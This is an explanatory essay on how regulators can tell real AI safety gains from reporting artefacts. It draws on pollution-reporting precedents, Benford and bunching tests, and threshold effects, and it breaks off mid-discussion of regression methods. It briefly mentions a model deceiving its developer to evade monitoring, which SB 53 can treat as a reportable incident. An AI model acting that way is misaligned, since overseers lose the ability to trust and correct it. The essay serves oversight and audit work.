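# Verifying that reported safety improvements in AI systems are real

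## What a fall in reported incidents can mean

When an AI developer reports 40 percent fewer incidents than the year before, a regulator has to work out whether the developer's systems have become safer. The same drop could appear if the systems failed just as often but the company noticed fewer failures, reported fewer of those it noticed, or used a narrower definition of "incident".

Verifying a reported safety improvement means working out how much of the change comes from the systems and how much from the way people find, count and disclose failures. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. California has a narrower requirement for a handful of leading developers, and New York's takes effect in 2027. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these laws makes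 the reports public. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from databases that researchers compile from news stories, and from what developers choose to publish.

The true rate is the number of harmful events or behaviours per unit of use, whether or not anyone records them. The reported rate is the number that appear in the published figures per unit of use. Both rates depend on exposure, which is the amount of use over which events could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. A reporting artefact is a change in the reported rate that does not come from a change in the true rate.

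Many published figures don't account for exposure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives online platforms' reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. It filed 126,597 in the first half of 2026, 69 percent more, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. During 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 300 million to about 850 million, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. That growth is large enough to account for most or all of the rise in reports.

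### Counts of events and rates in tests

Published AI safety figures come in two kinds. The first is a count of events outside the laboratory, such as a crash, a leak, or a chatbot encouraging someone to self-harm. These counts are incomplete because nobody sees every event. The second is the result of a behavioural test, in which a developer or outside tester runs a staged scenario many times to measure how often a model acts dangerously or dishonestly. The tester sees every run and knows the total, but does not know how closely the scenario resembles real use or whether the model behaves better because it recognises a test.

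Under California's SB 53, a model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can be a reportable "critical safety incident", but only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, according to the text reproduced in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

Analysts sometimes have to combine data from use with data from tests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that around 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported test results showing the share of acceptable answers that successive models gave in difficult self-harm conversations. Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures to examine whether chatbots had become more harmful to Americans who bring up suicide or self-harm. They took the test results to mean that ChatGPT's default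 model answered badly about 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. They then applied those shares to the estimated number of such conversations on all platforms.

The result was roughly 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.7. The total number of relevant conversations tripled over the same period, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent.

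This corrects a naive reading of the rising total, but nobody observed the 4 million bad conversations. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a test rate, so the fall in harm per conversation is the improvement in the tests, assumed to carry over to real use. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. They report that their model assigned a probability of 58.6 percent to the conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell, 9.8 percent to both having grown, and the rest to no conclusion.

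### Four factors in a reported rate

A raw count of incidents mixes the scale of use, the frequency of harm per unit of use, and people's propensity to observe and report it; Mengesha and colleagues build their method on separating them. The propensity to observe and report is worth splitting further, because its parts move for different reasons:

reported rate = *h* × *d* × *r* × *c*

Here *h* is the true rate, *d* the chance that someone notices an event, *r* the chance that a noticed event leads to a report, and *c* the chance that the report meets the definition in use and enters the published record. The raw count is the reported rate multiplied by exposure.

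| | *h* (per million uses) | *d* | *r* | *c* | Reported rate (per million uses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Same safety, less reporting | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Twice as safe, more reporting | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |

Suppose a system causes ten harmful events per million uses. People notice half of these events and report 40 percent of the ones they notice. Every report meets the company's definition of an incident, so the published rate is 2 per million uses. The next year, the company discourages staff from filing marginal cases, and the share of noticed events that are reported drops to 30 percent. It also narrows its definition so that a fifth of the reports no longer qualify. The published rate falls by 40 percent, to 1.2 per million, even though the system still causes ten harmful events per million uses.

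Suppose a second company with the same starting point halves its true rate to 5. It also installs better monitoring, which raises *d* to 0.9, and makes reporting easier, which raises *r* to 0.5. Its published rate rises to 2.25, although its system is twice as safe. A regulator who compared the two companies by their published trends would wrongly favor the first.

Only changes in the factors affect a trend. If a company always publishes one event in five, a 40 percent fall in its true rate will show up as a 40 percent fall in its reported rate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel between two periods. Their argument requires the method of measurement to stay the same, but there is good evidence that each of the three reporting factors can change.

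The chance of noticing a failure depends on who is looking for it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A company that cut back its complaints desk could miss many failures. Some harms are nearly invisible to any reporting system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report.

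Reported incidents can fall faster than actual harm even when nobody hides anything or changes the reporting rules. Suppose that half of the ten harmful events per million are sudden and half are slow, and that the record captures 40 percent of the sudden ones and none of the slow ones. The reported rate is again 2.0. If the developer fixes two of the five sudden failures, the reported rate falls by 40 percent but the true rate falls by only 20 percent. The average chance of an event being noticed has gone down because slow events now make up a larger share of the total.

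A change in the law can make incidents more or less likely to be reported. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Between those years, the REPORT Act widened what US platforms must report. NCMEC attributes the jump to the Act and considers the new figure more realistic. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that reports can trail events by days or months, so recent counts may be incomplete. Its model corrects for the usual delay and uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from surges in public attention.

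NCMEC's figures also show a failure in the last step, recording. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, of which Amazon submitted 1.1 million with no actionable information. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn recounts how two Bloomberg reporters found the explanation for the figures from the first half of the year, when Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 such reports. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for copies of known abuse images, and it said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which platforms ticked for different reasons, and for six months journalists and legislators took the total to mean a large number of AI-made images.

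Amazon also said that it had set its scanner to catch too much, and that a high percentage of the matches were false. The four-factor formula assumes that every report starts from a real event, so a fuller version adds a term for reports with no event behind them. Reports can also be duplicates. OpenAI says that it may file several about the same user or the same image. If Amazon stopped ticking the box, the AI-related total would fall by more than two-thirds from its 2025 level, but this would not be evidence that people were making less abuse material with AI.

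### The Toxics Release Inventory

A regulator reading an AI developer's figures will often know none of the three reporting factors. Industrial pollution is the best-studied precedent. Companies have reported their own pollution on a standard public form for decades, and they have an obvious interest in looking good. Researchers can sometimes check these reports by measuring the same chemicals independently.

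The main U.S. record of toxic chemical releases is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register in which plants report their own yearly releases of listed chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and a similar plant in West Virginia had a serious release in 1985 (EPA, *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*). The register relies on publicity rather than limits on pollution. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes it as a last-minute addition to the law that neither EPA nor most environmental groups cared much about.

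A reported figure can change greatly when reporting begins. In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals went into the air each year, and industry denounced the number as paranoia. When the Toxics Release Inventory began collecting reports, its first tally was 2.7 billion pounds.

A plant must report to the Toxics Release Inventory if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles enough of a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is more than 25,000 pounds a year manufactured or processed, or more than 10,000 pounds otherwise used, according to EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025). Some persistent chemicals have much lower thresholds, down to 0.1 gram for dioxins. Because the thresholds apply to the amount a plant handles, not the amount it releases,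 a plant that falls below them can drop out of the totals while still polluting.

Many of the toxic release figures that plants report are estimates. Under the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011), plants may use monitoring data they already have and must otherwise give "reasonable estimates". The section doesn't require them to measure anything beyond what other laws require. In practice, a plant may multiply its output by a published emission factor, or subtract the amount of a chemical that left in the product from the amount that came in. A senior manager has to certify the result, and the plant states in each filing which method it used, as EPA's *TRI Data Quality Program Information* explains. AI incident figures would be easier to check if they came with a similar note on method.

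Graham and Miller report that releases recorded in the register fell 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, and note that officials and others gave public disclosure much of the credit. Most of the fall came early, with a drop of 37 percent in the first five years and 10 percent in the next five. More recently, EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) announced falls of 21 percent from 2014 to 2023 and 54 percent from 1998 to 2023, and a senior official took them as proof that industry was improving its environmental performance. But the trend depends on the starting year. On the day of the announcement, Borst (2025), in *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*, observed that reported releases rose by about 10 percent between 2021 and 2023.

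Changes in reporting rules can look like changes in pollution, so EPA tells users to compare only years with consistent rules. Metal mines, power stations and several other industries reported for the first time in 1998. By the following year, the original manufacturers made up only about 30 percent of all reported releases, so pollution would have appeared to roughly triple to anyone comparing raw totals across the change. Graham and Miller's 46 percent decline leaves out the new industries, along with chemicals that joined or left the list. Late and corrected filings matter much less. According to EPA's *TRI Data Considerations* page, they changed one year's national release figure by 1.5 percent, far too little to explain a fall of 21 percent.

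Even when the list of chemicals stays the same, plants may change how they count their waste. Graham and Miller cite a study of waste that plants reported between 1991 and 1994, which found that half of the reductions were "paper changes". For instance, a plant might reclassify on-site recycling as in-process recovery, which the register does not cover. Paper changes could also raise the figures. When the pulp and paper industry adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold. Enough people suspected that reported reductions existed only on paper that the Hampshire Research Institute telephoned plants to ask about it. The survey appeared as *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998).

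If half of those reductions existed only on paper, the other half were real, and they look better when economic growth is taken into account. Between 1991 and 1999, reported releases fell by 28 percent while US manufacturing output rose by 48 percent, so reported releases per unit of output fell by about half. But a real fall can have causes that have little to do with cleaner production. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the entire reduction in releases to surface water after 1988. One had closed, one was running below capacity because demand was weak, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* uses data on petroleum refineries to examine a separate, disputed question, whether disclosure itself caused the reductions.

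### Where the comparison with AI is weak

People have to agree on what belongs in the category "incident" before they can count incidents. An industrial plant's methanol releases, by contrast, are a physical quantity. The plant may estimate them badly or dishonestly, but an outsider with the right instrument can measure them.

Laws and incident databases do not yet agree on what counts as an AI incident. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, and the developer catches it before any harm follows, the event is a near miss: it could have caused harm but did not. Under SB 53, it can be a critical safety incident if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It is not a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, whose definition covers only harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts near harm and could list it. Sidhu and colleagues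 say the field also has yet to settle when one incident ends and another begins, and whether a failure that recurs across thousands of conversations is one incident or thousands.

Incident totals depend heavily on the database and the method of counting. When Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. In a monitor run by the OECD, they found eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general commentary from the OECD entries, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Counting instances of harm instead of entries in the AI Incident Database gave a 2025 total between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two entries that described large groups of users or chatbots. All these figures concern the same harm in the same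 country, and an analyst could defend any of them.

Two people who examine an AI developer's records may agree on every fact and still count different numbers of incidents, because they classify the cases differently. A dispute over a plant's emissions, by contrast, can be settled by measurement. An outside check on AI incidents therefore has to examine the individual cases and the rule for classifying them before the total.

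The TRI has some of the same problems as AI incident counts. Its paper changes were also disputes about categories, and it adds up pounds of chemicals without regard to how toxic each one is, much as an incident count can count a trivial error the same as a death. Behavioural tests of AI systems are closer to emissions measurements than incident counts are, because an outsider with access to the same model can run the same scenario and check the developer's reported rate. However, the rerun does not show how often similar scenarios occur in use.

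## Signs of manipulation in the reported figures themselves

A regulator often has only a company's own figures to work with. Economists have found two useful checks for that situation. The first tests whether the leading digits of the reported numbers occur about as often as they would in honest data. The second looks for bunching, an unusually large number of reported values just on the favorable side of a cut-off. Both checks have exposed real problems in pollution data, but some simple ways of cheating show up in neither.

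### Benford's law

In many large collections of numbers, far more values begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law, named after the physicist who described the pattern in 1938, gives the share of values whose first non-zero digit is *k*:

P(first digit = *k*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*k*)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share (%) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

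Numbers that begin with 1 lie between 1 and 2, between 10 and 20, between 100 and 200, and so on. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance, those intervals take up 30.1 percent of the length, while the intervals for numbers that begin with 9 take up only 4.6 percent. If the data spread fairly evenly across several powers of ten, the share of values that begin with a given digit roughly matches the share of the scale its intervals take up. Toxic releases spread widely enough, from a single pound to hundreds of millions of pounds, but adult heights don't, since almost everyone's height in meters begins with 1.

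*The Effective Use of Benford's Law to Assist in Detecting Fraud* (Irwin, 2015) collects the mathematical reasons why so much data follows Benford's Law. Multiplying many random quantities together pushes the digits toward it, and so does pooling samples from many different distributions. Both apply to the TRI, which pools reports from thousands of plants and includes many figures calculated by multiplying by emission factors. The law also holds when the units change, so figures that follow it in pounds also follow it in kilograms.

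To test a set of reports, an analyst counts how many begin with each digit (*Oₖ*), works out how many should (*Eₖ*), and adds up the squared gaps:

χ² = Σ (*Oₖ* − *Eₖ*)² / *Eₖ*

Irwin compared the first digits of 7,390 reports of toxic releases into South Carolina's rivers and lakes with the frequencies predicted by Benford's law. For each digit, he squared the difference between the actual and expected counts, divided it by the expected count, and added up the results. About 1,301 reports should have begun with 2, and 1,284 did, which adds only 17²/1,301, or 0.2, to the total. Data that follow Benford's law give a total above 15.5 only one time in twenty. Irwin's total was 51.13, and he attributed the excess to too many reports beginning with 1. He wondered whether some plants had a reason to write 1,999 pounds instead of 2,000.

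Irwin describes the same data as conforming remarkably well to the law. The two statements are compatible because the chi-squared total grows with the number of reports. For example, a file might have 32 percent of its values beginning with 1, instead of 30.1 percent, with the other digits in their usual proportions to each other. The total would be about 1.7 for 1,000 reports, which is unremarkable, but about 17 for 10,000 reports, which fails the test. No real data follow the law exactly, so a large enough file will fail even if everyone reported honestly.

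### Digit tests on pollution reports

In 2000, when accounting firms were just starting to use digit tests to look for financial fraud, economists proposed that environmental regulators use them too. Their proposal included a trial on air emissions data from North Carolina.

In *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024), Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues applied the idea to 7,684 TRI sites in parts of the United States with declared flood disasters. They found that first digits, second digits and the first two digits together all fit Benford's Law closely. The shares of first digits differed from the expected shares by about a third of a percentage point on average. They used this average gap because chi-squared is too sensitive for files of more than about 5,000 records, although their discussion also cites a chi-squared test as confirming the fit.

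Osiecki and colleagues conclude that the self-reported data may be generally reliable, but that their study doesn't confirm any individual value. They also say that the result validates the data, which is too strong. If a few hundred plants had reported badly in different ways, the distribution of digits across the whole file might hardly have changed.

Plants' reported air emissions of lead had already failed a digit test, so lead was an obvious chemical to examine separately. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used Benford's law to compare lead reports from before and after 2001, when an EPA rule lowered the reporting threshold for lead. They concluded that the rule had made the reports significantly more accurate.

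This was puzzling because the rule came with tougher demands on plants to reduce pollution, while the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. A plant that considered only those factors would have had more reason to misreport than before. Zahran and colleagues suggest that plants invested in better reporting to meet the rule's specific requirements and because the public was increasingly aware of the dangers of lead. The investments may have been substantial, since EPA expected the reporting under its proposal to cost $992 million in present value, according to the Mercatus Center's *TRI Reporting of Lead and Lead Compounds*, a comment that opposed the change.

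Data may also fit Benford's law better after a threshold cut because the lower threshold brings in plants that handle smaller amounts. This widens the range of the data, which tends to improve the fit even if no plant has become more careful. To rule this out, an analyst would compare only the plants that reported in both periods.

### What the digits can't reveal

How well figures fit Benford's law doesn't depend on their units, so the law can't detect fraud that scales every figure by the same factor. If every plant in the country reported exactly half of its releases, the digits would fit as well as before, and the register would show a 50 percent fall in pollution. Digit tests work better for detecting numbers that people have invented or nudged past a round figure.

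A poor fit has many innocent explanations. Irwin lists incomplete data, an unrepresentative sample and heavy rounding alongside fraud. *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023) uses "misreporting" for both honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods, which is sensible because the digits alone can't distinguish them. A plant whose engineer rounds every estimate to the nearest 5,000 pounds will report unusual digits without hiding anything. A poor fit is therefore a good reason to ask for the plant's calculations, but not enough to justify a fine.

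### Jumps at a cut-off

In 2007 the Chinese city of Chengdu reported 52 days with an air pollution index just under the official limit for a relatively clean day, and none with an index just over it. The environmental consultant Steven Andrews found this pattern, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

China called a day with an index value of 100 or less a "blue-sky day" and used the number of such days to judge local governments. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a significant jump at this cut-off in figures from 37 large cities. It reports that cities competing for a national environmental award needed 80 percent blue-sky days from 2003 and 85 percent from 2007. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) describe a yearly assessment with a similar incentive. A city earned no points for air quality if fewer than 30 percent of its days were blue-sky days, and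 the full 20 points at 85 percent. In between, each extra day was worth about a tenth of a point. An official gained as much by changing a 102 to a 99 as by cleaning up a day of heavy smog, and the small change was much harder to notice.

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They concentrated on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across, which caused about 74 percent of the days that missed the blue-sky limit. Their test, which McCrary published in 2008, estimates how densely the readings are packed on each side of the cut-off. The analyst sorts the readings into narrow bins, fits one smooth curve to the bins below the cut-off and another to the bins above it, and takes the height of each curve at the cut-off itself. The test statistic is the difference between the logarithms of those heights:

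θ = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋

Here *f*₊ is the density just above the cut-off and *f*₋ the density just below. Without manipulation, the two should be nearly equal, so θ should be close to zero. If officials move readings from just above the cut-off to just below it, θ becomes negative. Ghanem and Zhang flagged a city when θ was more than 1.645 standard errors below zero. About 5 percent of cities that don't manipulate their readings would be flagged by chance.

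Ghanem and Zhang found suspicious jumps in about 50 percent of cities, according to the published abstract. Their 2013 draft lists 61 cities with jumps, or 55 percent, and found no such evidence in the other 50. Chance alone would have produced five or six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the flagged cities, but Shanghai was not. When Ghanem and Zhang repeated the test at two arbitrary cut-offs, where officials had nothing to gain, they found essentially no jumps.

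The test used pollutant concentrations because the published index can jump even without manipulation. The formula that converts concentrations into index values changes slope at certain points. For sulfur dioxide, the slope changes at 100, so honest readings would be three times as dense just above the limit as just below it. An analyst who tested the index directly could therefore miss real manipulation of the sulfur dioxide figures.

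Cities could also get under the limit legitimately. Some closed factories or restricted driving when they were short of blue-sky days, which briefly cleaned the air and could pile up readings somewhere below 100. But no city can control its air precisely enough to land at 99 instead of 101. Wind and chance would spread the readings smoothly across the limit, so Ghanem and Zhang treat a sharp jump there as suspicious, but not a pile-up below it. They still call their results "suggestive evidence".

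To identify which days officials altered, which the jump test can't do, Ghanem and Zhang matched neighboring cities in the same province and compared their index values on days with the same visibility, wind, temperature and rainfall. The weather data came from stations with no stake in the blue-sky count. If two neighbors had similar air but one consistently reported lower pollution under the same conditions, one of them was probably misreporting. Nine of the 13 pairs showed some evidence of this, mostly on days with high visibility and little wind. Residents are less likely to doubt a good reading on a clear day, and pollution disperses less when there is little wind. The method relies on the strong assumption that weather is a good enough proxy for true air quality.

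A statistically convincing jump doesn't mean a large amount of cheating. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that between 4 and 16.8 percent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days were manipulated, depending on the year.

### Beijing after the cut-off went away

Stoerk (2015), in *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, found that the city's official index fit Benford's law badly from 2008 to 2012 and closely from the start of 2013. Readings from a monitor at the US Embassy fit well throughout, so a change in the air was an unlikely explanation. The government dropped its blue-sky measure in 2013, which removed officials' reason to manipulate readings near 100.

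Benford's law worked here partly because the limit happened to be 100. Changing 102 to 99 changes the first digit from 1 to 9, the rarest first digit in unmanipulated data. If the limit had been 150, officials could have changed 152 to 149 every day without altering any first digits. Stoerk's comparison has other weak points. Beijing added fine particles and other pollutants to its index on the date the fit improved, and his official data end in March 2013. He also warns that his methods would miss a shift in the whole distribution of readings.

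Something close to that seems to have happened. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann (2021) compared official and US hourly readings of fine particles in five cities from January 2015 to June 2017. They looked for hours when the two readings departed from their usual relation. In Beijing they found 310 such hours, when chance would have produced about 208. The official readings were too low in most of them, and the gaps were more likely when the air was at its worst. Under the new rules, the government judged cities on their annual average pollution, so officials had most to gain by lowering the highest readings. Shanghai, which had passed the earlier jump test, showed no excess of such hours either.

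The decline in pollution was still real. Turiel and Kaufmann note that the US monitors recorded a fall of more than 25 percent in fine particles between 2013 and 2017. The official figures showed the right trend but were unreliable in detail, and neither a digit test nor a jump test could have established both facts.

### When rounding looks like cheating

Rounding creates false alarms in bunching tests. American water systems test for lead and report the value that 90 percent of their samples do not exceed. A result above 0.015 milligrams per liter forces the system to take costly corrective steps and notify the public. A system that measures 0.0153 and rounds to three decimal places reports exactly 0.015 and avoids both requirements, though it may have rounded every other result the same way.

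Ordinary bunching tests assume that honest data would be smooth, so they can mistake rounding for manipulation. *Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding* (Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to separate the two. Before the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, led to a state of emergency in 2016, about 3 percent of medium-sized water systems and 0.5 percent of small ones reported suspicious lead values exactly at a federal threshold, according to UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*. These clusters almost disappeared after the emergency drew national attention. Rounding alone would not obviously explain that change, though the study does not allege deliberate fraud.

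### Applying the tests to AI figures

Most published AI safety figures are unsuitable for digit tests. A common rule of thumb for chi-squared is to expect at least five values in every category. Since only 4.6 percent of values should begin with 9, an analyst needs about 110 comparable numbers. The searches of the AI Incident Database for chatbots and self-harm returned far fewer.

The system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, may contain hundreds of numbers, but many are percentages. If a model answers safely between 90 and 99 percent of the time on every test, every accurately reported score begins with 9. Small failure rates range more widely, but a rate from 200 runs can only be a multiple of half a percentage point, which also distorts how often each digit appears.

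Digit tests are more promising for yearly counts from many different platforms, such as their reports to NCMEC, because these counts can range from a handful to over a million. Even there, a digit test would not have caught the problem with Amazon's AI-related reports, because their total of 1.1 million would have been just one more number beginning with 1.

Bunching tests fit AI better, since AI rules and company policies contain many cut-offs, but they need a lot of data. A rough calculation using Ghanem and Zhang's error formula for the jump test shows how much. If the density of reports halves at the cut-off, an analyst might find 80 reports close below it and 40 close above. That gives a θ of −0.69 with a standard error of about 0.42, which is on the edge of significance. So even with 120 reports near the cut-off, the analyst has only about an even chance of detecting a very large distortion.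 An 80 percent chance requires about 280 reports. By comparison, Ghanem and Zhang had up to ten years of daily readings for each city.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is one candidate for the jump test because some laws apply only above a set threshold. But few developers train models near such a threshold, so the sample is tiny. A developer can also deliberately stop training just below the threshold, whereas a city can't choose its air quality to the nearest index point. A jump there could therefore come from false reports or from truthful reports by companies that stayed below the threshold on purpose. The test can't distinguish the two, so a regulator would need the training records.

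Severity grades look more useful. If staff grade each incident from 1 to 5 and the company must report those graded 4 or higher, a regulator would worry that serious incidents are being graded 3. A five-point scale is too coarse for the standard test for a jump at the reporting threshold, but the regulator could compare the share of 3s before and after the threshold changed, or with the share at a company that has a different threshold. This requires hundreds of graded incidents, including those below the threshold, so the regulator would have to ask for the full internal log.

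The last candidate is a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, when the developer has promised extra safeguards above some threshold. Each developer has its own tests and thresholds, so an analyst would have to convert the scores into distances from the threshold before pooling them, and even then would have only a few scores for each model. Manipulation may also be easier to hide than it was for Chinese cities, which had to report every day, before they knew how the year would turn out, and so found it hard to adjust the figures without leaving a jump. A developer can see all its results before publishing any, so it can rerun a test that came out slightly too high and publish the lower score. An auditor would therefore want the scores from every run, including those left out of the system card.

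## How reporting thresholds and definitions create apparent declines

Published figures can show a false decline even when every company reports honestly. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a chemical a year and releases 1,000 pounds of it, and the law requires a report from any plant that uses more than 10,000 pounds. The next year the plant cuts its use to 9,900 pounds. If it still releases the same share of the chemical, its releases fall by about 6 percent, to 943 pounds. But it no longer has to file a report, so its reported releases fall to zero.

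The error builds up over time. If ten of 100 such plants drop below the threshold each year, then after five years the releases recorded in the register will have halved, while actual releases will have fallen by less than 3 percent. In the four-factor formula, *c*, the chance that an event enters the published record, will have halved, while the true rate *h* will have barely changed.

Thresholds can also exaggerate a rise. A growing plant that crosses from 9,900 pounds to 10,500 appears in the register as a new source of pollution, although it was releasing almost as much the year before.

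### Plants that stopped reporting in Massachusetts

When a plant stops reporting a chemical to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, outsiders can't tell whether it stopped using the chemical or only cut its use to just below the reporting threshold. Massachusetts collects more information. Under a 1989 state law, plants there report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and the state form has an optional question about why a plant stopped reporting a chemical.

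Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used these data to estimate that the threshold accounted for up to 40 percent of the state's reported decline. An earlier version of the study, which she presented as Lori Snyder, gives the details and appears in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004).

In 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999, a Massachusetts plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. Plants answered an optional question about the reason in about a third of these cases. In two-thirds of the answers, the plant said it still used the chemical, but in an amount below the reporting threshold, which was 10,000 pounds for most plants. In only 19 percent, the plant said it had stopped using the chemical, for that year or for good.

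Bennear used a statistical model, fitted to the plants that answered the question, to predict the answers of those that left it blank. She found that a plant was more likely to have fallen below the threshold if it had already been close to it and had released little of the chemical. The model estimated that 72 percent of the unexplained cases had fallen below the threshold.

She then had to estimate how much these plants were still releasing, and tried three assumptions. "Total releases" in the table include waste that plants sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling.

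| Assumption about plants below the threshold | Fall in on-site releases, 1990–1999 | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| They release nothing | 75.7% | 53.9% |
| Their releases keep falling at the average rate for reporting plants | 68.2% | 36.4% |
| They go on releasing the last amount they reported | 43.1% | 30.9% |

Anyone who adds up the published figures makes the first assumption, usually without noticing. The figure of up to 40 percent comes from comparing the first row with the last. For total releases, 23 of the 54 percentage points disappear between those rows.

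That is a worst case, because it assumes that none of these plants cut its releases, although every one had cut its use of the chemical. Bennear offers some evidence that the assumption isn't absurd. In 287 cases, a plant dropped below the threshold and later returned, reporting on average 796 pounds more than when it left. But plants that move back and forth across the threshold may differ from those that leave for good. Under the middle assumption, the threshold accounts for about a third of the fall in total releases and only a tenth of the fall in on-site releases.

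The estimates also depend on the answers predicted for plants that left the question blank. When Bennear counted only plants that said they were below the threshold, the reporting threshold could explain at most 15 percent of the fall in total releases and 17 percent of the fall in on-site releases. These figures are probably too low, because this method treats every plant that didn't answer as having stopped its releases.

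On-site releases fell by at least 43 percent under every assumption tested, which means much of that improvement was real. The decline in total releases is less certain and depends on the starting year, because reported off-site waste jumped between 1990 and 1991. Measured from 1990, total releases fell by 36.7 percent in the reported figures and by 0.6 percent in the worst case.

The threshold had a larger effect on rankings of plants. Bennear sorted plants into quartiles by their reported releases, then again after adding the worst-case estimate of unreported releases. According to the published abstract, up to 45 percent of placements were wrong, but the counts in the 2004 version imply that about 55 percent changed and 45 percent stayed the same.

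The errors were concentrated among the plants that looked cleanest. In the 2004 version, two-thirds of the placements in the best quartile were wrong, compared with a quarter in the worst. A plant may have low reported releases because it pollutes little or because it uses several chemicals in amounts just below the reporting threshold, whereas a plant with very high reported releases is a heavy polluter even if some of its releases go unreported. A ranking of AI developers by reported incidents would have the same weakness, so the developer with the fewest reported incidents would deserve the closest scrutiny.

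Bennear warns against applying her percentages to the whole country. Massachusetts plants reported average releases of about 23,000 pounds, compared with 166,000 elsewhere, so more of them may have been near the threshold. The state also pressed plants to use fewer toxic chemicals.

### When the definition of an injury changed

In 2002 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator of workplace safety, changed its rules on which injuries employers had to record. Wiatrowski, of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the figures, describes the change in *Occupational injury and illness* (2004). Closing a cut with a butterfly bandage had counted as medical treatment, which made the injury recordable. The new rules classed it as first aid, so the injury no longer counted. Employers had recorded needle sticks only if the worker needed treatment, but now had to record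 any that might have involved another person's blood. That year hospitals overtook restaurants and bars as the industry with the most injuries, and Wiatrowski suggests needle sticks as a possible reason.

The Bureau advised against comparing 2002 with earlier years. Employers had kept that year's records only under the new rules, so nobody could calculate what the figures would have been under the old ones.

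An analysis published in 2007 tried to recover the effect from the trend. Reported injuries and illnesses in private industry had fallen by 35.8 percent between 1992 and 2003, from 6.8 million to 4.4 million. The researchers used join-point regression, which fits a chain of connected straight lines to the logarithm of the yearly counts. With two bends, the model is:

ln *y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *δ*₁ max(0, *t* − *τ*₁) + *δ*₂ max(0, *t* − *τ*₂)

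Here *yₜ* is the number of cases in year *t*, *b* is the initial slope, and *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ are the changes in slope at years *τ*₁ and *τ*₂. Because the model uses the logarithm of the counts, each slope is roughly a yearly percentage change. The software, rather than the analyst, selects the years that fit best, and it keeps a change in slope only if it improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

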